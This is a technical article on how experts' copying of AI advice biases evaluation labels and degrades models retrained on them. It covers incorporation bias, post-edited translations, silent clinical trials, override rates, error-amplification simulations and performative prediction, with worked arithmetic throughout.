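Scoring a model against labels that partly copy it is a form of incorporation bias. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, writing for emergency physicians, distinguish this from imperfect gold standard bias, which occurs when the reference standard contains mistakes. The clinic has both problems. In the example, the doctors' own mistakes lower the model's score, while copied advice raises it.

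Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detected blocked or broken shunts in children. Shunts are tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. Because there was no generally accepted standard, the researchers counted a shunt as faulty if a neurosurgeon decided to operate on it. The surgeons had undoubtedly used the scans to decide, so the study probably overestimated how many faults the scans could detect.

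Worster and Carpenter did not think the bias ruined the study, because the study had found that the scans performed poorly, and removing the bias would only have made them look worse. They would have been more concerned if the study had found that the scans performed excellently.

A developer can't always apply the same reasoning to a model, because a poor score against advised labels may understate the model's accuracy. In the example, the model is more accurate than its score suggests whenever the doctors copy less than 31% of the time. Catalog of Bias, a reference site on research methods, likewise warns that incorporation can falsely raise or lower a test's measured performance. The developer therefore needs some idea of the copying rate before treating a score as an upper limit.

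Updating the model doesn't remove the problem either. First10EM's *Incorporation bias* gives the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Researchers often compare a new troponin test with diagnoses that themselves relied on troponin, and the comparison is biased even if those diagnoses used a different troponin test. A similar bias arises when a new version of the clinic's model is compared with decisions that doctors made after seeing the previous version's advice, because the two versions will probably share mistakes.

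Researchers may have to choose between a flawed standard available for every patient and a better one available for only some. Karch et al. simulated this choice for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. Doctors diagnose living patients partly by testing for a protein called 14-3-3, so a study of that test's accuracy has incorporation bias if it relies on their diagnoses. An autopsy avoids this bias, but only a small fraction of patients have one, and they may not be typical. A clinic that scored its model only on patients who had a biopsy would have the same problem, which is one reason to choose clean test cases at random.

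### Translations scored against edited machine output

Companies that translate large amounts of text often have a person correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing. They can store the corrected text as the reference translation and score later systems by how closely their output matches it. Any reference favours translations that resemble it and penalises correct ones that do not, a problem that *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) calls reference bias. A post-edited reference favours the system that wrote the draft.

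Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, measured this at Amazon using 24,220 English passages and their post-edited Hindi translations. On average, the post-edited translations were closer to the old system's drafts than to a newer model's translations. The edit rate, roughly the number of changes needed divided by the length of the text, was 0.43 for the old system and 0.52 for the new one. The post-edited translation was closer to the old system's version for 55% of passages and to the new one's for 24%.

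A better translation system should come closer to an independent human translation, so the difference could in principle mean that the old system was better. Dhaipule and colleagues believe the newer model is better on most aspects of quality, but they don't publish a direct comparison. Their stronger evidence comes from several versions of the newer model that they trained and tested on 5,000 other passages. They measured quality as the share of passages that passed all seven of an AI judge's checks, on things such as accuracy, fluency and the company's style. They also calculated BLEU, a standard score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference.

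| Version of the newer model | Change in share passing all checks | BLEU against post-edited references |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 37.4 |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 |
| BAPO-Down | +7.4 points | 41.0 |
| StalePO | +14.9 points | 36.4 |

StalePO, the researchers' own method, produced the largest gain in quality and the lowest BLEU score. Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the passages also found a large gain of 13.8 points. But BAPO-Down improved on both measures, so higher quality did not always come with a lower BLEU score. StalePO did somewhat worse on the accuracy check, so its advantage came mainly from style and fluency.

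The low BLEU score was partly due to vocabulary. Amazon's style guide called for a conversational Hindi word for "enter", borrowed from English, but the post-edited references used a formal one, so a system that followed the guide lost points.

### Scores with and without the model's suggestions

The most direct experiment is to have people label the same items with and without a model's suggestions, then score the same model output against both sets of labels. Schroeder and colleagues did this with the New York community quotes, using the F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that appear in the labels with the share of the labels' tags that the model found.

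| Model | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Neither model's output changed between the two columns. A reader who saw only the second column would probably conclude that both models tag these quotes fairly well, although neither reached 0.5 against labels people made independently.

Under the copying formula, the score rises by *k*(1 − *q*), so the increase should be largest where the model and unaided people agree least. The results for individual themes broadly fit this pattern, although they measure F1 rather than accuracy. GPT-4's score for tagging health education and support rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussions of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. Exceptions included unmet community needs, where the score rose only from 0.45 to 0.55.

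Without an agreed truth for these themes, we can't tell which score is more accurate. Unaided workers often disagreed with each other, which would lower even a very good model's score. GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (an F1 score of 0.62) than either did with unaided workers. They may share a reading of the themes that differs from most people's, so labels made with one model's suggestions could also favour the other. Schroeder and colleagues did not test this, because they scored each model against labels made with its own suggestions.

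An earlier experiment found the same kind of inflation in a task with more formal rules. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who marked the grammatical structure of sentences by correcting a program's output. The program looked more accurate than it was when scored against these corrected labels, which were also worse than labels people produced from scratch.

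Developers sometimes have to accept this problem because their product is an assistant. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to help experts judge whether clinical trials have a high risk of bias. The experts could see and change all of the model's output, and the developers used the resulting labels to evaluate the tool. The developers acknowledge that seeing the output probably biased the evaluation. They could count the experts' changes but could not know what the experts would have written without the tool.

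### Why a low override rate is not evidence of quality

The override rate, the share of advice that experts overrule, is one minus the model's measured accuracy. In the clinic where doctors copy the advice half the time, they record something else for 14.5% of patients, so the model appears to be 85.5% accurate. Organisations may cite a low override rate as a sign that a model works well, but it adds no information to the measured accuracy.

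The override rate is also a poor measure of label accuracy. Suppose doctors overrule an 80% accurate model on 14.5% of patients. The share of correct labels will be 94.5% if they overrule it only when it is wrong, but 65.5% if they do so only when it is right. An override rate of zero could mean that the model is always right or that nobody is checking it.

How much AI advice distorts labels depends partly on who reviews them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data. Those with more negative attitudes to AI changed the annotations more often. They made more unnecessary changes but missed fewer mistakes, and were more accurate overall. An organisation that chose reviewers who liked AI might therefore get fewer corrections and worse labels.

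The reviewers did not seem to adjust to the system's quality, at least over a short session. The accuracy of the first three annotations had no effect on how they handled the next seven. If this is true elsewhere, a low override rate is not evidence that experts have tested the model and learned to trust it.

Agreement between experts, which researchers often treat as a sign that labels are reliable, is weaker evidence if the experts all saw the same advice. Schroeder and colleagues point out that shared suggestions automatically raise agreement. The experts' confidence may not be good evidence of reliability either. The crowdworkers said they understood the task better when they had suggestions, but they failed simple test questions about as often as the unaided workers did.

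### Silent trials

Before launch, a hospital can avoid contaminating the labels by hiding the predictions. *STEP* (2026) defines a silent trial as running a model that no longer changes on current patients in its intended setting, without showing clinicians its output. The hospital stores the predictions and later compares them with what happened. Clinicians can't copy advice they haven't seen, so *k* is zero.

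A silent trial can find serious faults that earlier tests miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from its training data. When the team ran it silently at a Toronto children's hospital in late 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed. The main cause seems to have been a change in image format from JPEG to PNG. The AUC rose to 0.85 once the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

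The surgeons had not seen the predictions, so the model could not have influenced their decisions. But the labels still depended on those decisions, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. When labels come from unaided judgement, a silent trial measures *q*, the agreement between the model and the experts. In the clinic example, *q* is 71% even though the model is 80% accurate. To measure accuracy, the trial also needs a way to determine the correct labels without relying on the experts' opinion.

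Checking a model's predictions against the truth is easier for some questions than others. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test, at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, of a model that predicted how long each child would stay. The researchers could compare its predictions for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 with the actual lengths of stay. But many silent trials may lack such a check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against the clinical truth at the site. The review also found no formal guidelines for running these trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in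 medicine* (2026) urges regulators and hospitals to create them.

Even a well-run silent trial can't show what will happen once doctors see the model's advice. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) make this point about models retrained after launch in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, and use simulations to study the problem instead. A silent trial can't show how often doctors will copy the model or which of its mistakes they will catch, and the feedback loop depends on both.

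A model can appear to improve when it is launched. If doctors start copying the clinic's model half the time, its measured accuracy rises from 71% in the silent trial to 85.5% in use. A developer unaware of the copying might conclude that the model works better in practice than in testing. The increase could instead be used to estimate the copying rate, since (0.855 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.5, provided that the patients and the doctors' own accuracy had stayed the same.

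Silent trials of later versions are less reliable if an earlier version is still giving advice. The developer can hide version 2's predictions, but the doctors still see version 1's, and their decisions become the labels used to score both. In the example, version 2 would score 76% in its silent trial and version 1 would score 85.5%, although version 2 is more accurate. To compare them fairly, the hospital would have to hide both models' predictions for the test cases or determine the correct labels in some other way.

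## What repeated retraining on advised labels does to a model

Training a model's next version on labels partly copied from the current version's output can change the model, whereas scoring a model against such labels only produces a misleading number. If version 2 learns version 1's mistakes and doctors then copy version 2, the mistakes can grow from one version to the next. Adam and colleagues simulated this process in 2020 and again in 2022, when they called it error amplification.

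### One round of the 2020 simulation

The simulation used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital, dated from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The model predicted death from 47 features, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. No doctor had seen its predictions while treating these patients, so Adam and colleagues had to simulate its influence. They trained a first model on correctly labelled records, set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 20%, and then gave it new patients in batches. For each batch, the program took these steps:

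1. The current model scores every patient and raises an alarm for those above the threshold.
2. When the alarm is false, meaning that the patient in fact survived, the program changes the stored label to "died" with a set probability. This probability is the copying rate, *k*, for false alarms.
3. Every other label stays correct, including the labels of patients who died without an alarm.
4. The program retrains the model on the stored labels.
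5. It resets the threshold so that the false positive rate, measured against the stored labels, is 20% again.

Adam and colleagues then tested the model on separate patients whose labels it could not affect. A changed label represents a patient who dies because a false alarm led doctors to switch to palliative care. The arithmetic would be the same if the labels were diagnoses recorded by doctors who copied some false alarms and were otherwise always right.

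Suppose a batch has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die and 900 survive, and *k* is 1. The model raises false alarms for 20% of the survivors, so the program stores 180 of them as deaths. The file then has 280 recorded deaths, 64% of which are false.

Step 5 can add to the problem, even though it looks like a safeguard. The file lists only 720 survivors, and the new threshold has to produce alarms for 20% of them, or 144. If the retrained model has also learned to flag patients like the 180 mislabelled ones, it will raise false alarms for 324 of every 900 survivors, an actual false positive rate of 36%. The next two rounds would raise the actual rate to 49% and 59%, while the developer would still measure 20% each time. After *n* rounds of retraining, the actual rate would be 1 − 0.8^(*n*+1).

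This calculation exaggerates the speed because it assumes the model trains only on the latest batch and repeats all its earlier false alarms. Resetting the threshold is also not the only cause of the loop. When Adam and colleagues left the threshold alone, the loop became stronger, probably because training on too many death labels raises patients' scores in general and pushes more survivors over a fixed threshold.

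### Rising false alarms and a steady AUC

The steady AUC mentioned earlier comes from logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements. Adam and colleagues shuffled the records, then used 10% to train the model, 70% to update it and 20% to test it. The false positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates, but the model's ranking of patients hardly changed, so its AUC hardly changed either. Its scores also became less reliable as probabilities.

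AUC did not stay flat for every type of model. In another experiment, Adam and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and kept the records in order by year. One forest learned from the 1996 and 1997 records and was never retrained. Another was retrained every year on correct labels, and a third on labels that its own false alarms had altered. Yearly retraining on correct labels gave a much higher AUC than no retraining, but the forest retrained on altered labels ended up with a lower AUC than the one that was never retrained.

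A hospital would therefore be wrong to assume that an updated model is at least as good as the old one. It would also struggle to notice the decline, because it would have only the altered labels and not the correct ones that Adam and colleagues could check their models against.

### Which records to retrain on

The damage also depended on which records the program used for retraining and how thoroughly it refitted the model. Adam and colleagues compared several retraining schedules using logistic regression.

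| Retraining schedule | Rise in the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| One small adjustment, using only the latest batch | Largest |
| Full refit on the past year's records | Among the largest |
| One small adjustment, using all new records but not the original training set | Steep at first, then close to a full refit on everything |
| One small adjustment, using all records | Among the smallest |
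| Full refit on all records | Among the smallest |

Earlier work on the same hospital's data had recommended refitting on the past year's records, because a model refitted this way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. With a feedback loop, the same schedule was one of the worst. It discards the original records, whose labels are the most useful for correcting the model's mistakes because they predate the model and its advice can't have affected them.

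Another set of runs suggests how much a large stock of clean records can help. The runs used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The false positive rate started at 5%. It rose to 25.4% after 40 new cases when the model was first trained on 100 records, but was still 5.1% after 440 new cases when it was first trained on 1,000. The feedback loop may not explain all of this difference. Only about two of the 40 new cases would be false alarms, so the rise to 25.4% may partly reflect how unstable a model is when trained on so few patients.

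Models can also recover. On artificial data with ten features and a simple relationship between the features and the answer, performance fell at first and then improved, but it did not recover on the hospital records. Adam and colleagues attribute the recovery to correct labels accumulating alongside the false ones, and to the task being easy enough for the model to learn the right answer once it had enough correct labels.

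### How much the experts copy

When the simulated doctors copied the model in a fixed 50% to 90% of cases, the false positive rate rose more slowly than when they always copied it. The curves looked similar whether the doctors' own false positive rate was 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, so the model's false alarms seem to have mattered much more than the doctors'.

Adam and colleagues also let trust in the model fall as it got worse, by setting the copying rate to one minus the model's latest false positive rate. A model with a false positive rate of 60%, for example, would be copied 40% of the time. If *f* is the false positive rate, copied false alarms then affect a share *f*(1 − *f*) of survivors, which is at most 25%.

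Falling trust slowed the rise for XGBoost but not for the random forest. The difference arose because the simulated doctors judged the model by its false positive rate on the original, correctly labelled training records, as the newer labels were unreliable. The random forest's threshold rose quickly as the program adjusted it to hold the measured rate at 20%. The higher threshold produced fewer false alarms on the old records, so the doctors trusted the forest more. Real doctors might be misled in a similar way if they judged a model by its results on old cases, and they would rarely have a set of correct labels to check it against.

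In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues compared two models that would produce the same number of false labels in the first round. One had a false positive rate of 20%, and doctors copied its false alarms half the time. The other had a rate of 10%, and doctors always copied its false alarms. With 900 survivors, each would produce 90 false labels. The model that doctors copied half the time deteriorated considerably less.

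They attribute this to which labels were wrong. Copying half the false alarms at random leaves many similar patients with correct labels, which counteract the mistake. Raising the threshold removes only the false alarms with the lowest scores, so the survivors about whom the model is most wrong all still get false labels. Doctors who sometimes overrule the model may therefore protect the training data more than a count of wrong labels would suggest.

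### Thresholds, model size and regularisation

In the 2022 experiments, Adam and colleagues looked for choices a developer could make before launch to slow the damage. For most of the experiments, they assumed that every false alarm became a label. They used neural networks with up to four hidden layers (the layers of calculation between input and output) and treated logistic regression as a network with none.

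Developers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure. On the hospital records, that threshold had a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues instead looked among thresholds with an acceptable F1 score and chose one with a rate of 0.09. With 900 survivors and 100 deaths, the first threshold would lead to 171 survivors being recorded as deaths and the second to 81, so most of the recorded deaths would be real only with the second.

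After 2002, the stricter threshold produced models with a higher AUC on average. A threshold can't affect the AUC of an already trained model, but in the loop it determines which labels change and therefore what the next model learns. Choosing the threshold that maximized F1 gave higher F1 scores at first, but the four-layer network ended with a higher F1 score under the stricter threshold.

With enough data, a developer can simulate several updates for each acceptable threshold and choose the threshold with the best average performance over time. The result depends on what the developer assumes about people copying the model's advice.

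No single false positive rate is safe for every task. If 99% of cases are negative, a rate of 1% produces almost as many false positive labels as there are real positive cases. If only 1% of cases are negative, the same rate produces one false positive label in every 10,000 cases.

Deeper networks deteriorated much more than logistic regression when the starting false positive rate was 20%, but at 10% the number of layers made no clear difference. Adam and colleagues think that the larger networks were better able to fit the false labels. Without a feedback loop, the four-layer network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. A developer who compared the two on clean records could therefore choose the one that would deteriorate more after launch.

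Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, substantially reduced the problem in the four-layer network. Adam and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network. Both also improved the network's initial performance, and dropout worked slightly better. Some methods for handling wrong labels act on the data instead, for example by discarding or reweighting suspect labels.

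### The share of contaminated data

Adam and colleagues also give a formula for how many false labels to expect. Adding the copying rate and using the number of truly negative cases, it becomes

contaminated share = *k*·*f*·*N*₋ / (*N*_old + *N*_new)

where *f* is the model's false positive rate, *N*₋ is the number of new cases that are truly negative, *N*_old is the number of clean older cases kept for training, and *N*_new is the number of new cases.

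Suppose a developer has 5,000 clean cases and collects 10,000 new ones, of which 9,000 are truly negative. If the model has a false positive rate of 20% and the people it advises copy every false alarm, 1,800 of the new labels will be false positives.

| Training data | False labels | Total cases | Contaminated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases and the first half of the new ones | 900 | 10,000 | 9% |
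| Old cases and all the new ones | 1,800 | 15,000 | 12% |
| New cases only | 1,800 | 10,000 | 18% |

The original formula starts from the number of negatives left in the file after the false labels are added, which is 7,200 here. Dividing that by 1 − *f*, or 0.8, gives the 9,000 true negatives. Putting 9,000 into the original formula would make the adjustment twice and give 2,250 false labels instead of 1,800.

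The 12% of labels that are wrong are all false positives. If 10% of the old cases are also positive, the combined file has 1,500 real positives and 1,800 false ones, so 55% of its positive labels are wrong. Without the old cases, the figure is 64%.

The formula also holds the false positive rate constant, although the simulations suggest that it would rise. If it doubled to 40% for the second half of the new cases, the combined file would contain 2,700 false labels, or 18% of the total. Less copying would lower that share. With a copying rate of 50% and a constant false positive rate of 20%, 6% of the labels in the combined file would be false.

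Each update can teach a model its own mistakes, so Adam and colleagues tested whether more frequent retraining does more damage. They added the same total number of records in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,500. When they kept all the old records, batch size made no significant difference. When they kept only the most recent 5,000, smaller and more frequent updates did significantly more damage, and the difference appeared once the original records had been dropped. They found the same pattern in a dataset for predicting people's incomes, so it isn't specific to intensive care.

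### A loop that did not make the model worse

A particle-physics simulation had a more encouraging result. Experiments such as those at the Large Hadron Collider need operators, called shifters, to inspect charts for detector faults that could spoil the data. Shifters are usually not experts. In *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*, Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues (2024) tested whether an algorithm could learn the task from shifters' answers.

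The charts and the shifters were simulated. The algorithm saw 2,000 charts one at a time, about 30% of which represented faults. It received a reward of 1 when it agreed with the shifter and −1 when it did not. Jullian Parra and colleagues then measured its accuracy against the truth.

In one version of the experiment, the shifter gave the wrong answer at random 30% of the time and never saw the algorithm's output. The algorithm's accuracy rose above the shifter's 70%, as one would expect when the errors are random.

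In the other version, the shifter also saw the algorithm's answer and how confident it was, and sometimes adopted that answer. The probability that the shifter did so was less than 1% when the algorithm's confidence was 60%, about 48% when it was 70%, and about 94% when it was 80%. The algorithm was therefore learning partly from its own earlier output, but its accuracy still rose above 70%. Jullian Parra and colleagues don't quantify the difference between the two versions, so the influence may have reduced the gain without cancelling it.

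The intensive-care simulations differ in several ways that could explain the opposite result. The most important is probably how accurate the labels are without advice. In the basic intensive-care simulation, those labels are always correct, so copying can only make them worse. The shifter is right only 70% of the time, so copying a more accurate algorithm improves the labels. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a model becomes more accurate by retraining on a combination of its own predictions and its original noisy labels. One explanation is that the predictions average out some of the noise.

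Timing probably helped too. An untrained algorithm has low confidence in its answers, so the simulated shifter mostly ignored them until the algorithm had learned something from unaided answers. The task was also fairly easy, because normal and faulty charts came from differently shaped curves. The experiment did not include a recognisable group of charts that the algorithm consistently got wrong, and copied errors would do the most harm in such a group.

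Jullian Parra and colleagues expect shifters' biases to be the main difficulty in practice. Their result shows that a model can still learn in a feedback loop when people's errors are random, but not what would happen if people and the algorithm tended to make the same mistakes.

### One direction of error

The runaway growth in the intensive-care simulations depends on the model's errors adding positive labels but never removing any. The positive labels include everyone who died, plus the survivors whose false alarms were copied, so each new model learns to raise more alarms.

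If experts copied every answer, positive or negative, the labels would match the model's predictions and retraining would provide no signal for changing the model. Jullian Parra and colleagues make this point about a shifter who always follows the algorithm. The model's existing mistakes would persist without growing.

Adam and colleagues say that their results would hold in reverse if only missed cases could change labels. That direction may be more relevant to medical imaging. Baltay and colleagues warn that a model trained on data with systematically missed findings will miss the same kinds of findings, and that people are especially likely to overlook what the AI missed because nothing prompts them to look again. In the NHS experiment described earlier, the AI's missed cancers misled readers but its false alarms did not, so a loop in breast screening might make each new model miss more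 cancers. Neither of the two Adam simulations tested influence in both directions at once, although one would expect both when doctors record diagnoses.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a two-way case mathematically. In one part of the paper, a fixed share of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest from a reliable source. If we treat the model's share as the copying rate, *k*, each retraining multiplies the gap between the model and the reliable source by *k*. When *k* is 0.4, 16% of the original gap remains after two rounds and about 1% after five. The gap shrinks towards zero as long as *k* is less than 1, even if most of the data come from the model.

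This result differs from the intensive-care simulations because the copied labels are different. In Hardt's model, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would receive a positive label 30% of the time. With a decision threshold of 0.2, the same patient would trigger an alarm every time, and a doctor who copied the alarm would always record a positive label. Hardt also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them exactly. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that feedback loops always run away, but it is not evidence that a hospital's model would correct itself.

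Hardt's analysis also shows that errors fade much more slowly if a developer keeps all the data that earlier models generated. When half of every new batch comes from the model, the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* rounds, instead of halving each round. Keeping old records helped in the intensive-care simulations because the oldest ones were clean. Old advised labels don't provide this protection, so a developer needs to know when experts first saw the model's advice.

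Regularisation helps in both the theory and the 2022 simulations. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when the model's influence is strong enough that it would otherwise diverge. Adam and colleagues used different penalties and also found that limiting how freely the model could respond to the labels reduced the damage.

### Other simulations and evidence from practice

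How closely people follow the model affects more than the speed of the loop. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) uses artificial data to study models that predict a number, such as a price. It varies how often a prediction influences the stored answer and how far that answer differs from the prediction.

| How people used the predictions | Gap between predictions and stored answers |
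|---|---|
| Always, and followed them exactly | Shrank towards zero |
| Always, but followed them very loosely | Kept growing |
| In 10% of cases, and followed them fairly loosely | Stayed about the same |

The shrinking gap is the most misleading result, because the model would appear to become nearly perfect while increasingly predicting its own output. Veprikov and colleagues tested only linear models and two artificial datasets, so their results are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

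Errors can also grow for a while and then level off, as they did in a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). The simulation modelled a recommendation system in which a positive decision made a positive outcome 20% more likely and a negative decision made it 20% less likely. The model started without bias, but its predictions drifted away from the true values for about 10,000 steps and then stayed about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. The errors probably stopped growing at this stable point because each decision had a limited effect.

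All these studies simulate the people as well as the loop, using a formula to set how often people copy the advice. Real doctors may catch some mistakes more easily than others, and they might stop using a model that raised alarms for half their patients. The first intensive-care simulation also began with a false positive rate of 20% in a population where only 10% died, so false labels outnumbered real deaths from the start. Adam and colleagues describe it as a worst-case analysis. The simulation is good evidence that retraining can make a model worse, but not of how quickly a hospital's model would decline.

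Evidence from working systems is harder to find. Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper cites a retrospective study by Malik (2020) of Zestimate, the property website Zillow's model for estimating house prices. Malik found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by pushing prices up after it had overestimated them. However, its predictions affected a market price rather than an expert's recorded judgement.

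Recent medical reviews still rely on the early simulations. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) uses the 2020 study to explain how feedback loops can degrade clinical models, and repeats the study's finding that retraining on the full history is safer than using only recent data. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues also warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) that retraining can reinforce a model's false prognosis. They recommend continuing to monitor and improve models after launch, but say that evidence and guidance on how to update them are scarce.

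## When the loop improves the model and when it makes it worse

Retraining on advised decisions should improve a model if people who see its advice decide more accurately than the model does alone. Little improvement of this kind was possible in the intensive-care simulations, because their labels started out correct.

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate, then compared the answers with labels from high-quality raters. Individuals working alone were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI system that searched the web 87.7%.

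The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, labeling 60.5% of them correctly, compared with 71.3% for the majority answer from unaided people. The researchers kept the AI's answers for the other sentences and had people label these 280. When they could see the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, the combined labels were 91.3% accurate, better than those from people or the AI alone.

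Judging by the published figures, the AI mislabelled roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it labelled by itself. These mistakes make up about three-quarters of the errors in the combined labels. Jain and colleagues did not train a new model on these labels.

People's accuracy also depended on which parts of the AI's output they saw. On the 280 hard sentences, seeing the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not reduce it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing the verdict lowered both the spoil rate, *d*, and the catch rate, *c*.

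In a later round, the raters had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. The search results and quotations no longer improved their answers on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made their answers worse.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that change the data they are later retrained on. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank may charge a borrower a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

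A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it would give rise to. Suppose an event would happen 70% of the time without a model's influence, and a prediction above 50% raises that rate by a tenth of the difference. A model that predicts 70% raises the rate to 72%, so the next version predicts 72%, and retraining soon settles at about 72.2%. The optimal prediction is 75%, even though the event then happens only 72.5% of the time, because pushing the rate further from 50% makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish this kind of steering from learning.

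Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, where *ε* measures how strongly the data respond, *β* limits how quickly the slope of the error function can change, and *γ* is the function's minimum curvature. If this ratio is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. If the data respond abruptly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so successive models alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

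Changes in trust could abruptly alter how people use the model. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a blog post, points out that even an update that makes the model more accurate may conflict with what people expect from it. They might then stop trusting it and make every decision themselves.

The theory measures error against data that the model helped to produce, so for advised labels it doesn't measure whether the model's diagnoses are correct. Even a very bad model would count as both stable and optimal if doctors copied all its diagnoses.

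### The curve and the 45-degree line

Sühr and colleagues adapt this theory by also measuring quality against the truth. They plot the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of people's decisions with its advice on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. People improve on the advice where the curve lies above this line and do worse than the advice where it lies below.

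The graph can be used to follow the model through repeated retraining:

1. Start at the first model's quality and move vertically to the curve. This gives the quality of the labels.
2. Assume that the next model exactly matches the quality of those labels, and move horizontally to the 45-degree line.
3. Repeat from there with the new model.

The path ends at a stable point, where the curve meets the line. If people never do worse than the model, whatever its quality, each version is at least as good as the last, while quality never rises if people never do better than the model. The proofs that both cases reach a stable point in a finite number of steps assume that quality has upper and lower limits and that the organisation ignores differences below some minimum size.

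A real curve could be above the line in some places and below it in others. If it is continuous, it has at least one stable point and may have several. The organisation would want the highest one, but it can't tell where it is on the graph without knowing the true labels.

### An illustration with catch and spoil rates

A simple version of the curve follows from the earlier formula for label accuracy. If the next model is as accurate as its labels, its accuracy is

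new *a* = *a*·(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)·*c*

The model's accuracy stops changing at *a* = *c*/(*c* + *d*), where the errors that doctors correct, (1 − *a*)·*c*, equal the errors they introduce, *a*·*d*. Each round multiplies the accuracy's distance from this value by 1 − *c* − *d*.

Suppose two clinics start with the same model, which is right for 80% of patients. In the first, doctors correct 20% of its mistakes and overturn 2% of its right answers. In the second, they correct 10% and overturn 5%.

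| Version of the model | First clinic (*c* = 0.2, *d* = 0.02) | Second clinic (*c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 84.3% | 76.3% |
| 6 | 87.8% | 72.6% |
| 11 | 90.0% | 69.3% |
| Stable point | 90.9% | 66.7% |

The doctors in the second clinic change twice as large a share of the model's wrong answers as of its right ones, but that is not enough to make the labels more accurate than the model. An 80% accurate model gives four right answers for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than four times the spoil rate. For a 95% accurate model, it must be more than 19 times the spoil rate.

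The same behaviour can therefore improve a weak model and damage a strong one. On the hard sentences in the Google DeepMind study, people who saw the search results and quotations had a catch rate of 64.0% and a spoil rate of 20.7%. Their labels were 73.3% accurate, above the AI's 60.5%. If the AI had been 80% accurate and the two rates had stayed the same, their labels would have been less accurate than the AI's, at 76%.

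If doctors copy at random, the earlier formulas for *c* and *d* put the stable point at *h*, their unaided accuracy, for any copying rate *k* below 1. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by *k*, as in Hardt's analysis, so copying only slows the approach to *h*. Even when *k* is 90%, nine-tenths of the gap closes within 22 rounds.

In the earlier example, copying 40% of the advice of an 85% accurate model raised the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 82%. But a model trained on those labels would be only 82% accurate, the next only 80.8%, and the advantage would soon disappear. To keep a model above their own unaided accuracy, the doctors have to be better than chance at choosing which advice to copy.

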